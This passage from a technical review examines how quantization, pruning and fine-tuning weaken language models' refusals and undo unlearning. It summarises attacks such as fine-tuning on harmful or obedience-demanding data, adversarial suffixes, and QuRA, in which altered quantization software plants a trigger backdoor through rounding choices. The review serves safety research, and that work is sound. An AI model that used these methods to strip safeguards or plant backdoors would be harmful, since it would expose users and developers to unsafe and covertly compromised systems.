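| Llama-2-7B-Chat (0.3% at the start) | Fine-tuning only, 16 bits | not given | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| | AQLM | 18.5% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| | LLM-QAT | 16.9% | 82.9% | 71.2% |
| | QLoRA | 42.3% | 83.4% | 85.3% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct (9.2% at the start) | Fine-tuning only, 16 bits | not given | 59.1% | 42.3% |
| | AQLM | 25.3% | 69.9% | 55.4% |
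| | LLM-QAT | 20.7% | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| | QLoRA | 39.4% | 68.6% | 61.3% |

The choice of data mattered far more than the number of bits. AQLM's 8-bit copies of Llama had attack success rates of 17.1%, 73.3% and 75.3%, depending on the data, close to the 4-bit results. An ordinary quality check would not have revealed the damage. After training on 100 harmful examples, the 4-bit LLM-QAT copy complied with 93.8% of harmful requests but scored 6.52 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, close to the original's 6.65.

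### How much of the damage is ordinary fine-tuning

AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA, as used here, train on the examples. If the examples pair harmful requests with harmful answers, the model learns to give such answers, whatever the precision of its weights. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect without quantization. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 3% of the time, compared with 40% when 5% of the training samples were malicious.

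The fine-tuning-only rows give a rough idea of how much quantization adds. For Llama, fine-tuning alone produced 58% to 70% of the increase with openly harmful data, and 82% to 90% with identity-shifting data. The rest may not all be due to quantization, because the methods also train the model in different ways. With more data, the gap between the AQLM copy and the full-precision model almost disappears. After 100 harmful examples, the full-precision model reached 80.3% and the AQLM copy 81.9%, while LLM-QAT and QLoRA were still 13 to 15 points above full precision.

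The appendix unfortunately has no such comparison for benign data, the case that matters to people who quantize a model in good faith. A separate table gives an attack success rate of 23.9% for plain NF4, the format used by QLoRA, but doesn't name the model. If it was Llama, training on harmless chats raised the attack success rate by about 18 points beyond the effect of rounding. That would be plausible, since Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which harmless fine-tuning also weakened refusals.

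According to the appendix, the models also trained for different numbers of passes over the three datasets: one over the benign data, five over the openly harmful data and ten over the identity-shifting data. It's also unclear whether the benign set had only ten conversations. One pass over ten chats is so little training that it would be surprising if it raised QLoRA's attack success rate to 42.3%. Another table in the paper reports almost the same figure, 42.2%, and names the dataset as UltraChat_200k, a far larger collection.

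The models were also tested with different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before the user's message. The prompt for models trained on the identity-shifting data demanded absolute obedience, while the other models got a milder one telling them to be helpful and always carry out instructions. *Q-resafe* concludes that the identity-shifting data do more damage than openly harmful data, but the harsher prompt could explain the difference.

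The paper's text and tables also report different figures. For LLM-QAT on Llama, the table gives 82.9% for identity-shifting data and 71.2% for openly harmful data, while the text gives 82.1% and 83.7%, which reverses the order. For Gemma with openly harmful data, the table gives 52.9% and the text 67.5%. None of these discrepancies comes close to closing the gap between benign and harmful data, but they make the ranking of the two harmful datasets unreliable.

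The AWQ result in *Q-resafe* can't show how calibration data affect safety, because the experiment never varied the sample text that AWQ uses to choose its scales. The paper treats AWQ as a method that needs no dataset and repeats the same figure, 42.4% for Llama at 4 bits, in all three columns. That figure also comes from a different attack, which changes the sampling settings until the model produces a harmful answer. At the setting where AWQ reached 42.4%, the unquantized model was at 25.1%, so quantization added about 17 points. Elsewhere the paper reports 17.4% rather than 42.4% for the same model and method, without explaining the difference.

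### Text that guides the rounding but does not train the model

GPTQ, AWQ and SparseGPT try to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to the original output, while Wanda uses the text only to measure the size of the inputs when it scores weights. Unlike fine-tuning, none of these methods trains the model to produce the text, including any harmful answers in it.

Jiang, Chen and Tian (2026), in *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization*, tested something close to this by adding questions and answers from benchmark training sets to general calibration text. They then quantized models to 2 bits with SignRound V2, a method that improves its rounding over 200 steps. Average accuracy on ten tasks rose by 1.83 points across six models. When they repeated the test on five of the models with wrong answers marked as correct, about 90% of the gain remained.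 The gain was concentrated in the tasks that the added text came from. Three tasks chosen because they had suffered most from quantization gained 3.86 points, while five tasks with no related text gained 0.20.

So the calibration text seems to affect which inputs the quantizer handles accurately much more than it affects the model's answers. If that also holds for safety, including harmful requests might protect refusals, because the quantizer would be optimized to preserve the original model's response to them. But if the text also includes harmful answers, the recorded inputs would include those of a model partway through a compliant reply, and the quantizer would be optimized to preserve the model's behaviour there too.

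At 4 bits, Jiang and colleagues found almost no effect on average accuracy. The change ranged from −0.08 to +0.01 points across GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant (which learns where to clip large weights) and SignRound V2. He, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, found much larger effects on individual skills. They compressed LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with calibration text on different subjects. These are the scores for LLaMA3-8B after 4-bit GPTQ:

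| Calibration text | Common sense | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 65.2 | 31.2 | 34.8 |
| Common-sense questions | 68.8 | 28.4 | 31.4 |
| Maths questions | 63.2 | 36.9 | 32.2 |
| Questions about code | 62.8 | 29.8 | 39.3 |

Calibration data on each subject helped the matching skill and usually hurt the other two. The language of the data also mattered. The same model scored only 16.7 in maths when calibrated on Japanese web text instead of English.

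The two results conflict less than they seem to. Jiang and colleagues kept general text in 128 of 208 documents and averaged over ten tasks, none of which required the model to write code or work through a maths problem. He and colleagues replaced all the text and reported each skill separately. When one skill improves and another gets worse, an average can hide both changes. Refusing harmful requests is also a specific behaviour, so the results for individual skills are probably the better guide, although He and colleagues did not test refusals.

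Pruning was more sensitive than quantization to the calibration text in relative terms. For Qwen2.5-7B, calibration text about code raised the code score by 30% under SparseGPT, from 13.5 to 17.5, and by 11% under AWQ, from 62.1 to 68.7. This makes sense, since pruning removes weights entirely, while quantization only makes them less accurate.

### Why text from a single domain can backfire

Even if calibration text protects the skills it covers, using only text from the task that matters can make the quantized model worse. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found this in *Beyond Activation Alignment* when they mixed Wikipedia text with maths problems in different proportions. LLaMA-3-8B scored 68.3 on average with maths problems alone and 68.9 with an even mix. The best mix for Qwen2.5-7B was about three quarters Wikipedia.

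Their explanation uses the same kind of matrix H that SparseGPT builds from a layer's calibration inputs. Suppose the calibration data are maths problems, in which two of the layer's inputs are always equal. If the quantizer makes one input's weight 0.1 too large and the other's 0.1 too small, the errors cancel. In other text the inputs might be 1 and −1, and the errors would then add up to 0.2. The quantizer doesn't account for this error because H is computed only from the maths problems.

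Wang and colleagues found that when the calibration data contained only maths text, the inputs to layers important for reasoning varied in fewer independent directions. The effective rank of H, which measures the number of such directions, fell from 6 to 3, and the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest eigenvalue, more than doubled. Errors in the neglected directions then add almost nothing to the loss the quantizer minimizes, so they can grow. Including general text makes those errors add to the loss again.

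The difference of 0.6 points is small, but *UniComp* (2026) reports a much larger one. When the calibration text contained only reasoning problems, a quantized model's score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell from 79.55 to 54.57, while its reasoning hardly changed. The same kind of text substantially improved reasoning in pruned models. He and colleagues saw common-sense scores fall by only about 2 points when they calibrated GPTQ on maths questions, so a drop as large as the one in *UniComp* is not inevitable.

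If a company calibrates a model only on its own medical or legal documents, the model could lose refusals in the same way, because those documents would rarely contain dangerous requests. Calibrating only on refusals could instead damage everything else the model does. Both are predictions based on the mathematics and on tests of other skills.

### The few experiments that measure refusals

Chhabra and Khalili (2025) came closest to a direct test in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and changed only the calibration text, using either harmful requests from AdvBench with Llama-2's refusals or general instructions from Alpaca, a common training set, without any safety-related prompts.

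They then sent the models 100 other AdvBench requests, first as written and then with an adversarial suffix, a string meant to keep a model from refusing. The table shows attack success rates.

| Model and test | Unpruned | Pruned with refusal text | Pruned with general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, plain requests | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| Llama-2, adversarial suffix | 9% | 13% | 24% |
| Llama-3, plain requests | 1% | 1% | 4% |
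| Llama-3, adversarial suffix | 1% | 4% | 13% |

(The unpruned Llama-2 complied with 16% of plain requests here and 0.3% in *Q-resafe*. Chhabra and Khalili left out the markers that normally surround a user's message, which may explain the gap.)

Refusal text helped mainly against the suffixes, and it did so in both models. On plain requests it made no difference for Llama-2, and the 3-point difference for Llama-3 amounts to three prompts. The suffix results fit Wanda's scoring rule, since calibrating on general text gives low scores to weights whose inputs are large only on harmful requests.

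The test has limits. The calibration and test requests did not overlap, but they came from the same list and resemble one another, so the benefit may be smaller for other kinds of harmful request. Deleting half the weights is also a much harsher change than 4-bit quantization. The experiment compared safety text with neutral text, and neither contained harmful answers, so it does not show what harmful text would do.

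*Q-realign* puts harmful requests into a quantizer's calibration data, and its models become safer. The method is designed to preserve the model's activations on harmless prompts, but to push its activations on harmful prompts towards the region where the model refuses. For the Llama model trained on data with 5% malicious samples, this lowered the rate of harmful answers from 40% to 8% at 8 bits. The result shows that harmful prompts in calibration data don't necessarily make a model less safe, because their effect depends on how the method uses them. It doesn't show what they do in ordinary calibration, which treats them the same as harmless prompts.

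Some related work chooses calibration text to protect other behaviour. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) tries to preserve a model's confidence and its tendency to abstain when unsure. *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025) tests whether adding TruthfulQA data to web text makes it easier to detect when a pruned model is lying. Egashira and colleagues wrote security-aware calibration samples for their study of attacks on pruning.

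There seems to be no published experiment that changes only the calibration text for GPTQ or AWQ, the two most common quantizers that use it, and measures a chat model's refusals. There is indirect reason to expect some effect, because the default and AWQ copies in Kaya's study affected Llama's refusals differently despite having the same format and 4.5 bits per weight. Calibration text influences the pattern of rounding errors, so different texts could plausibly lead to different refusal rates.

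A good experiment would need several random samples each of harmful and benign calibration text. Even harmless changes to a model flip some of its answers, so with only one sample of each, researchers could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the content.

### Poisoned calibration

An attacker might tamper with the calibration step. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest published example, an attack called QuRA. The victim has a clean model and clean calibration data, but runs quantization software that someone has altered. The software copies the calibration samples and adds a trigger to the copies, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. It then uses both sets of samples to decide how to round the weights.

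This attack works because a quantizer can round a weight up or down, and many combinations give nearly the same accuracy on normal inputs. The altered software picks a combination that also makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. Each change is at most one quantization step, but the effects build up from layer to layer. Quantizing to 4 bits leaves more room for this than quantizing to 8 because the steps are larger.

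Chen and colleagues tested image classifiers and text classifiers built on BERT, an older language model. At 4 bits, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the image models, and accuracy on normal images was at most 1.87 points lower than with ordinary quantization. A user who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the attack. But the full-precision model stays clean, so quantizing it again with trusted software should produce a clean copy.

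QuRA tampers with the software, which then changes the calibration data. An attacker who could change only the calibration text would have far less control, because unmodified software is still designed to match the original model on whatever text it receives. The attacker could leave out harmful requests so that the weights behind refusals got low scores or larger rounding errors, but the web text that many tools use by default already contains few such requests. There seems to be no public test of whether carefully chosen text could damage a chat model's refusals more than this default does.

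## Unlearned knowledge that returns after quantization

Quantization can undo a developer's deliberate change to a model, even if nobody tampers with the software or the calibration text. The clearest evidence comes from unlearning, which is further training that makes a finished model behave as if it had never seen certain material. A developer might do this after a copyright complaint or a request under the EU's "right to be forgotten", because retraining a large model without the material would cost too much. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model that seems to have forgotten a text can reproduce much of it again after plain rounding to 4 bits.

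### Forgetting at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues used two models from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. One is LLaMA-2 7B further trained on BBC news articles, and the other is ICLM-7B further trained on the Harry Potter novels and a fan wiki about them. The task was to remove what the first model had learned from some of the articles but keep what it had learned from the rest, and to remove what the second had learned from the novels but keep what it had learned from the wiki. MUSE also supplies models trained only on the material to be kept, which show what real forgetting would look like.

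The experiment covered two ways of removing text. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so the model becomes less likely to produce the text. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the text as a bad answer and makes it less likely than it was in the original model. Used alone, both reduced the model's score on the retained material to zero. Developers therefore add a second term to the loss, either the ordinary training loss on the retained text or a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's.

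The main test gives a model the start of a removed passage and scores how closely its continuation matches the real one, from 0 to 100.

| Model | News, full precision | News, 8 bits | News, 4 bits | Novels, full precision | Novels, 8 bits | Novels, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 40.8 | 34.2 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Never saw the removed text | 20.8 | not given | 18.5 | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |
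| Gradient ascent + retained text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 14.1 | 15.3 | 33.8 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO + retained text | 0.3 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 16.6 | 17.0 | 34.1 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

Almost no unlearned knowledge returned at 8 bits, but at 4 bits most of the models reproduced far more of the unlearned text than a model that had never seen it. Zhang and colleagues also tried AWQ and GPTQ on the news models, using general calibration text, and got much the same results as with plain rounding.

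Besides restoring the forgotten material, quantization undid the damage that unlearning had done to the model's performance on material it was meant to keep. Quantization normally makes a model slightly worse, but after gradient ascent with the KL penalty, the news model's score on the retained articles rose from 23.1 at full precision to 45.8 at 4 bits. The quantized original model scored 48.2.

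According to the abstract, the methods that protect general ability left an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% at 4 bits, although *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites the second figure as "up to 83%". Retention also depends on the baseline. In one example from the unlearning paper, retention on the novels rises from 13% to 89%. The 89% comes from dividing the unlearned model's score of 75.6 by 85.3, the original model's score after quantization. Dividing by the original model's full-precision score of 99.8 would give 76%. Averaged over all eight 4-bit scores for unlearned models in the table, retention is 80% with the quantized baseline and 56% with the full-precision one.

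Neither percentage accounts for the 13.6 that a model scores without ever seeing the novels. The recovery is still large on a scale that runs from that model to the quantized original, where gradient ascent with the KL penalty reaches 86% on the novels and 97% on the news.

The 8-bit result is less certain. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) also found 8-bit copies of Llama-2-7B generally close to full precision. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on made-up facts and found that 8-bit quantization clearly weakened unlearning. After gradient ascent with training on retained text, the memorization score was 4.24 out of 10 at full precision, 5.32 at 8 bits and 5.94 at 4 bits, compared with 5.80 for the original model.

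### How far a weight must move

Zhang and colleagues explain the recovery by rounding intervals. Take the example block from the first section, with its step of 0.117. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.12 to 0.15, the quantized weight is still 0.117 and the change disappears. If it moves the weight to 0.18, the quantized weight becomes 0.234 and the change survives. In general, a change δ to a weight w survives plain rounding with step Δ only if

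round((w + δ)/Δ) ≠ round(w/Δ)

The paper's stated requirement that the change exceed a full step is too strict. The move from 0.12 to 0.18 is only about half a step, and a weight that starts next to a boundary needs to move much less. A change of a full step Δ always survives. If weights lie evenly across their intervals, a smaller change δ survives with probability |δ|/Δ. A change of 0.03 would survive in about a quarter of weights, and a change of 0.001 in fewer than 1%. At 8 bits the step in this block is only 0.0065, so a change of 0.001 would survive in about 15% of weights and a change of 0.03 in all of them.

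Unlearning tends to make small changes because large ones damage the rest of the model. The second loss term keeps the model close to the original, and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, is low. MUSE uses a peak rate of 0.00001, compared with 0.0003 for the original training of Llama-3-8B. Many weights could therefore stay within their intervals, and the quantized model would be nearly the same as it would have been without unlearning.

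Ranjan and colleagues tried to measure this directly. They report that two standard unlearning methods moved only 0.7% and 0.9% of the updated weights by at least half a 4-bit step, while their own method moved 5.6% that far. However, they also report a median change of 1.18 half-steps under their method, which would normally mean that more than half of the weights moved by at least half a step. The percentages are therefore hard to trust, though the ranking of the methods is plausible.

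### Small updates may not be the whole explanation

A weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a whole step. If a change of 0.001 pushes fewer than 1% of weights across a boundary, each of those weights moves by 0.117, so the average change across all weights is still 0.001. Rounding concentrates a small update in a few weights and makes it much noisier, rather than simply deleting it.

The learning rate can't be the full explanation either, because what a model learns at a low rate can survive quantization. MUSE's developers trained the model on the novels at a rate of 0.00001 for five passes through the data, and Zhang and colleagues used the same rate and number of passes to remove them. At 4 bits, the model from before unlearning still scored 85.3 on reciting the novels, so quantization preserved most of what it had learned but undid most of the unlearning. The comparison isn't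 exact, since the original training also covered the wiki, and so probably involved more updates, and had no term limiting how far the model could change.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation, based on how sensitive the result of unlearning is to small errors. For a rounding error ε, the loss is approximately

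L(W + ε) ≈ L(W) + gᵀε + ½ εᵀHε

where g is the slope of the loss at the current weights W and H is its curvature. Where the curvature is high, a small error raises the loss a lot. Wang and colleagues plotted the loss around an unlearned news model and found it much more sharply curved for forgetting than for retained knowledge. Forgetting, on this view, works only in a narrow region of possible weights, and rounding pushes the model out of it.

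If sharp curvature causes the text to return, random noise as large as the rounding error should bring it back too. If rounding erases the update, the quantized unlearned model should closely resemble the quantized original. Three of the four news models in the table are within one point of the quantized original, which favours erased updates, although noise might also uncover knowledge that the model had never lost. Kaya used such noise to study refusals, and the same test on unlearned models would help decide between the two explanations.

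### Unlearning that survives 4 bits

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, SURE, raises the learning rate tenfold so that more weights cross a boundary. To limit the damage, it updates only the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text. On the novels, SURE cut the 4-bit score from 75.6 to 16.4 for gradient ascent with the KL penalty, and from 66.0 to zero for NPO with retained text.

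The method lowered scores on retained material by 6 to 16 points at 4 bits. One model also lost its small remaining ability to answer trivia questions, and the results depend heavily on the settings. A model can also recite less without knowing less. After NPO with the KL penalty and SURE, the 4-bit model scored 36.9 on questions about the novels, almost the same as the quantized original's 36.8.

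Wang and colleagues' method finds the weights that matter most for forgetting relative to retained knowledge, and rounds them during unlearning so that the model learns to forget despite the error. It also updates only selected layers. These are its 4-bit scores on the news articles, next to SURE's:

| Unlearning method | Recitation: standard | SURE | Wang and colleagues | Retained knowledge: standard | SURE | Wang and colleagues |
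|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retained text | 25.0 | 21.2 | 21.1 | 47.7 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 33.8 | 19.3 | 22.2 | 45.8 | 32.5 | 38.9 |
| NPO + retained text | 33.2 | 21.1 | 21.8 | 48.2 | 32.0 | 37.2 |
| NPO + KL penalty | 34.1 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 30.7 | 31.6 |

A 4-bit model that had never seen the removed articles scored 18.5 for recitation and 46.5 for retained knowledge. Both methods come close to that recitation score, but their retained knowledge scores are 8 to 16 points lower. Wang and colleagues' method keeps somewhat more of the useful knowledge but usually leaves slightly more recitation.

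Ranjan and colleagues also concentrate the changes in a few layers, chosen by how strongly each affects the unwanted material compared with the rest of the material. At 4 bits, their method had a memorization score of 2.44 out of 10, about the same as the 2.42 for SURE with NPO, and kept slightly more useful knowledge (2.04 against 1.80). However, its memorization score was still about double the 1.24 measured at full precision.

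*QUAIL* (2026) builds rounding into the loss by penalizing weight changes smaller than half a quantization step. However, rounding can still erase a larger change. In the example block, 0.07 and 0.14 differ by more than half a step, but both round to 0.117. The paper lists weights near a rounding boundary as a problem for future work.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports 4-bit recitation scores of 5.8 on the news and 0.9 on the novels, well below the 20.1 and 14.0 of quantized models that were never trained on the text. Scores that low aren't necessarily better, because if a model continues certain passages unusually badly, someone could work out that its developer had removed them. On questions about the material, the scores were closer to those of the models never trained on it, at 28.8 on the news (compared with 35.4) and 25.5 on the novels (compared with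 24.4).

### Whether lost refusals have the same cause

Safety training also adjusts a model that has already learned most of what it knows, so rounding the weights might restore the less cautious model that existed before. Nobody seems to have measured how many of the weight changes from a chat model's safety training survive rounding to 4 bits, so the evidence is indirect.

The most suggestive result is in an appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper. One method in their tests on famous people trains the model to say that it doesn't know the answer to questions about a person, rather than trying to remove the knowledge. This lowered the model's score on such questions from 76.4 to 25.7, but rounding to 4 bits raised it again to 47.3. On questions designed to get around the training, rounding raised the score from 34.2 to 66.9, not far below the original model's 77.7. Rounding therefore removed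 much of a trained refusal, but the refusal was narrow and the training brief, and a chat model's safety training is usually far more extensive.

Behaviour from fine-tuning can disappear even at 8 bits. In *DAQ*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3 to talk in a particular style, which raised its style score from 0.215 to 1.709 out of 2. Quantizing the model to an 8-bit floating-point format cut the score to 1.081 but hardly changed its general ability. Choosing quantization scales to minimize rounding error lowered the score further, to as low as 0.260. Choosing them to preserve the direction of fine-tuning's weight changes fully restored the style.

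This is strong evidence that a quantizer can erase fine-tuning while accurately reproducing the weights. It may also be an unusually bad case. DeepSeek released V3 in an 8-bit format, so before the style training its weights, unlike those of most chat models, already had values that such a format can represent exactly. Small changes would start near the middle of a rounding interval, where rounding erases them most easily.

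Wee and colleagues say that quantized chat models revert to their pre-trained behaviour, and propose a loss that pushes them away from it, but their scores don't establish that the reversion happens. On a multiple-choice safety test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 50.3 before chat training and 62.6 after it. When the chat model's weights and activations were stored in 4 bits using four of the better existing methods, it scored between 51.6 and 57.5. That could be partial reversion, but the quantized models also did worse on general tasks than the full-precision model did either before or after chat training, so ordinary damage from quantization would also explain the drop.

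Rounding away a training update can't explain every loss of refusals under quantization. Xu and colleagues saw refusals disappear when they quantized only the key-value cache, which leaves every weight unchanged. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache complied with 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused. Its overall refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, because it began refusing other requests it had previously answered.

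Kaya's results for Llama-3.2-3B are more direct evidence. If 4-bit rounding restored the pre-trained model, the 4-bit copy should have complied with more jailbreak prompts, but it complied with fewer. Random noise also had little effect on average, so refusals in that model don't seem to depend on a narrow region of weights, as Wang and colleagues say forgetting does. Chhabra and Khalili found the refusal direction almost unchanged in 8-bit models, but most unlearning survives 8-bit quantization too, so their finding is little evidence about 4-bit models.

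Reversion is therefore a real risk for a small, late correction, such as brief training to block one topic. It is a much weaker explanation for why extensively trained chat models lose refusals, and Kadadekar's measurements don't show whether reversion contributed to the losses.

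## Compression methods designed to keep safety behaviour

An ordinary quantizer is designed to reproduce a model's numbers, and it preserves refusals only as a by-product. Several research groups have tried to protect refusals directly. Some change what the quantizer optimizes, some keep selected weights at high precision, and some retrain the model after rounding it. The largest gains come from repairing models that were already badly damaged, and the gains over a good ordinary quantizer are much smaller.

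### A loss that pushes away from the pre-trained model

Most quantizers minimize the error in each layer's output and treat all errors alike. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety*, replace this objective. (They revised the paper in March 2026 and renamed it *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*.) They suspect that quantized chat models drift back towards their pre-trained versions, so their loss compares the quantized model with both:

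L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_Q)

Here p_chat, p_base and p_Q are the next-token probabilities of the chat model, the pre-trained model and the quantized model. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they match. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model, and the second pushes it away from the pre-trained model. The weight α sets the strength of this push and is 0.75 in the main experiments.

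Each term covers only 500 of Llama-3.1's 128,000 tokens, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The pull term uses the tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probabilities, and the push term uses those whose probabilities differ most between the chat and pre-trained models.

The method leaves the weights W alone while it minimizes this loss. It learns a transformation T for each layer, based on the identity

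WX = (WT)(T⁻¹X)

T cancels out and leaves the layer's output unchanged unless values are rounded. Because T affects which rounding errors occur, the optimizer can search for a T whose errors raise the loss only slightly. GPTQ then does the final rounding. Calibration uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text, and the whole process takes 26 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with 22 minutes for OSTQuant, the method it extends.

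The main test is SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The quantized models in the table store both weights and activations in 4 bits.

| Model | Pre-trained, 16 bits | Chat model, 16 bits | Chat model, OSTQuant | Chat model, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.7 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 57.8 |

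OSTQuant was the best existing method on all three models. On a fourth, Qwen2-7B, the contrastive loss scored 66.8 and OSTQuant scored 66.5. Only Llama-3.1 gained more than a point, and that gain depends on the settings. Llama-3.1 scored 57.5 with the pull alone and between 58.1 and 59.0 with the push added at four other strengths, so the typical benefit is closer to 1 point than to 2.6.

General ability changed little. The average score on 11 standard tasks was 0.2 points higher than with OSTQuant for Llama-3.1, but 1.1 points lower for Llama-2 and 0.4 points lower for Mistral.

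The mathematical justification is flawed. According to an appendix, the loss with α = 1 and all tokens included is lowest when the quantized model matches the chat model exactly. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and the pre-trained model gives "Sure" 60% and "Sorry" 40%, while the chat model gives each 50%. With α = 1, the loss has no minimum because it keeps falling as the quantized model's probability of "Sure" approaches zero. With α = 0.75, the loss is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to p_chat − α · p_base, which is 0.05 for "Sure" and 0.20 for "Sorry". The quantized model would then give "Sorry" 80%, compared with the chat model's 50%.

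The experiments show the same instability. When Wee and colleagues applied both terms to the whole vocabulary and raised α from 0.75 to 1, Llama-3.1's perplexity jumped from 10.68 to more than 69,000. With their choice of 500 tokens, it stayed at 8.43. The restriction evidently matters a lot, but the loss can still reward a model for exaggerating what it learned in chat training, which might make it refuse too many requests.

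### Whether the contrastive loss really needs no safety data

Wee and colleagues correctly say that their method needs no special safety data, since it calibrates on Wikipedia. Unlike ordinary quantizers, however, it needs the pre-trained model. Developers of open models often publish that model, but someone who has only the chat model can't use the method.

It's also doubtful that the push isolates safety. Wikipedia text contains no dangerous requests, so the 500 selected tokens are those that chat training changed most on that text. Many of these changes could be stylistic. Mistral's SafetyBench score also rose, even though its chat version had no explicit safety training, according to the paper. The loss probably preserves the effects of chat training in general, including safety.

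That could still be useful, but SafetyBench is a weak test of it. A model can pick the safe option in a multiple-choice question and then help with a crime when someone asks it to. Wee and colleagues also measured attack success with AdvBench on Qwen2-7B, where their method did better than the other quantizers they compared. The SafetyBench gain was smallest on that model, at 0.3 points, so multiple-choice scores may be weak evidence either way about whether a model will refuse harmful requests.

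### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

A more direct approach is to find the weights that matter for safety and not round them. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* gives each weight a safety score:

score(w) = I_safe(w) − β · I_general(w)

The term I is the weight's average squared gradient, which measures how sharply the loss responds to a small change in the weight. I_safe uses 128 examples from AdvBench, and I_general uses 128 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset. A second score, for fairness, compares sentences about social stereotypes with Wikipedia text. The method adds the two scores, keeps the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits, and uses AWQ to round the rest to 4 bits.

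The subtraction gives higher scores to weights that matter more for safety than for everything else. With β = 1, the value in the main experiments, a weight with I_safe = 0.09 and I_general = 0.01 scores 0.08. A weight with I_safe = 0.25 and I_general = 0.30 scores −0.05, so the method would round it first, even though it matters more for safety than the other weight.

Protecting 60% of the weights by keeping them at 16 bits gives up most of the benefit of quantizing to 4 bits. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, so a model with 8 billion weights needs about 11 GB, compared with 4 GB fully quantized and 16 GB unquantized. This excludes the memory needed to record which weights are protected. Mixing precisions within a layer is also harder to run efficiently on hardware.

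Protecting a smaller share of the weights may be enough. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, full-precision Llama-3.1-8B had an attack success rate of 6.1%. The rate was 4.3% with 60% of the weights protected and 4.8% with 20% protected. Protecting 20% would average 6.4 bits per weight, but accuracy on SafetyBench fell from 76.5 to 73.8 at that level.

Protecting the weights did not noticeably reduce general ability. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, was 74.4% with protected weights, 72.1% with plain AWQ and 66.8% at full precision. Rounding is unlikely to make a model more helpful, so the differences probably come more from the test than from the methods.

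In a similar experiment with AWQ, *Q-resafe* skips its usual retraining and just keeps the most important weights at 16 bits. Under the attack that varies the sampling settings, this lowered Llama-2's attack success rate from 42.4% to 25.0%, about the same as before quantization.

The two papers score weights differently. *Q-resafe* uses the SNIP score, which multiplies a weight by its gradient and does not account for general ability. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* compares this score with its own on Llama-3.1 and concludes that its own is better. The safety results are mixed. SNIP gave lower attack success on Do-Not-Answer at every share of protected weights, for example 3.4% against 4.8% when 20% of weights were protected. The new score did better on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, with attack success of 6.7% against 9.3%.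 Its advantage is clearer on tests of social bias.

### Larger losses in Korean and Arabic

Most safety tests of quantized models are in English, which may hide some of the damage. The same study used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful requests in each language. In English, AWQ and GPTQ made little difference. The largest drop in safe answers was 4.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B under GPTQ. The table shows the share of safe answers in Korean and Arabic.

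| Model | Language | Full precision | AWQ | GPTQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 45.3% | 43.9% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 6.9% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 15.3% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 80.2% | 74.5% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 89.1% |

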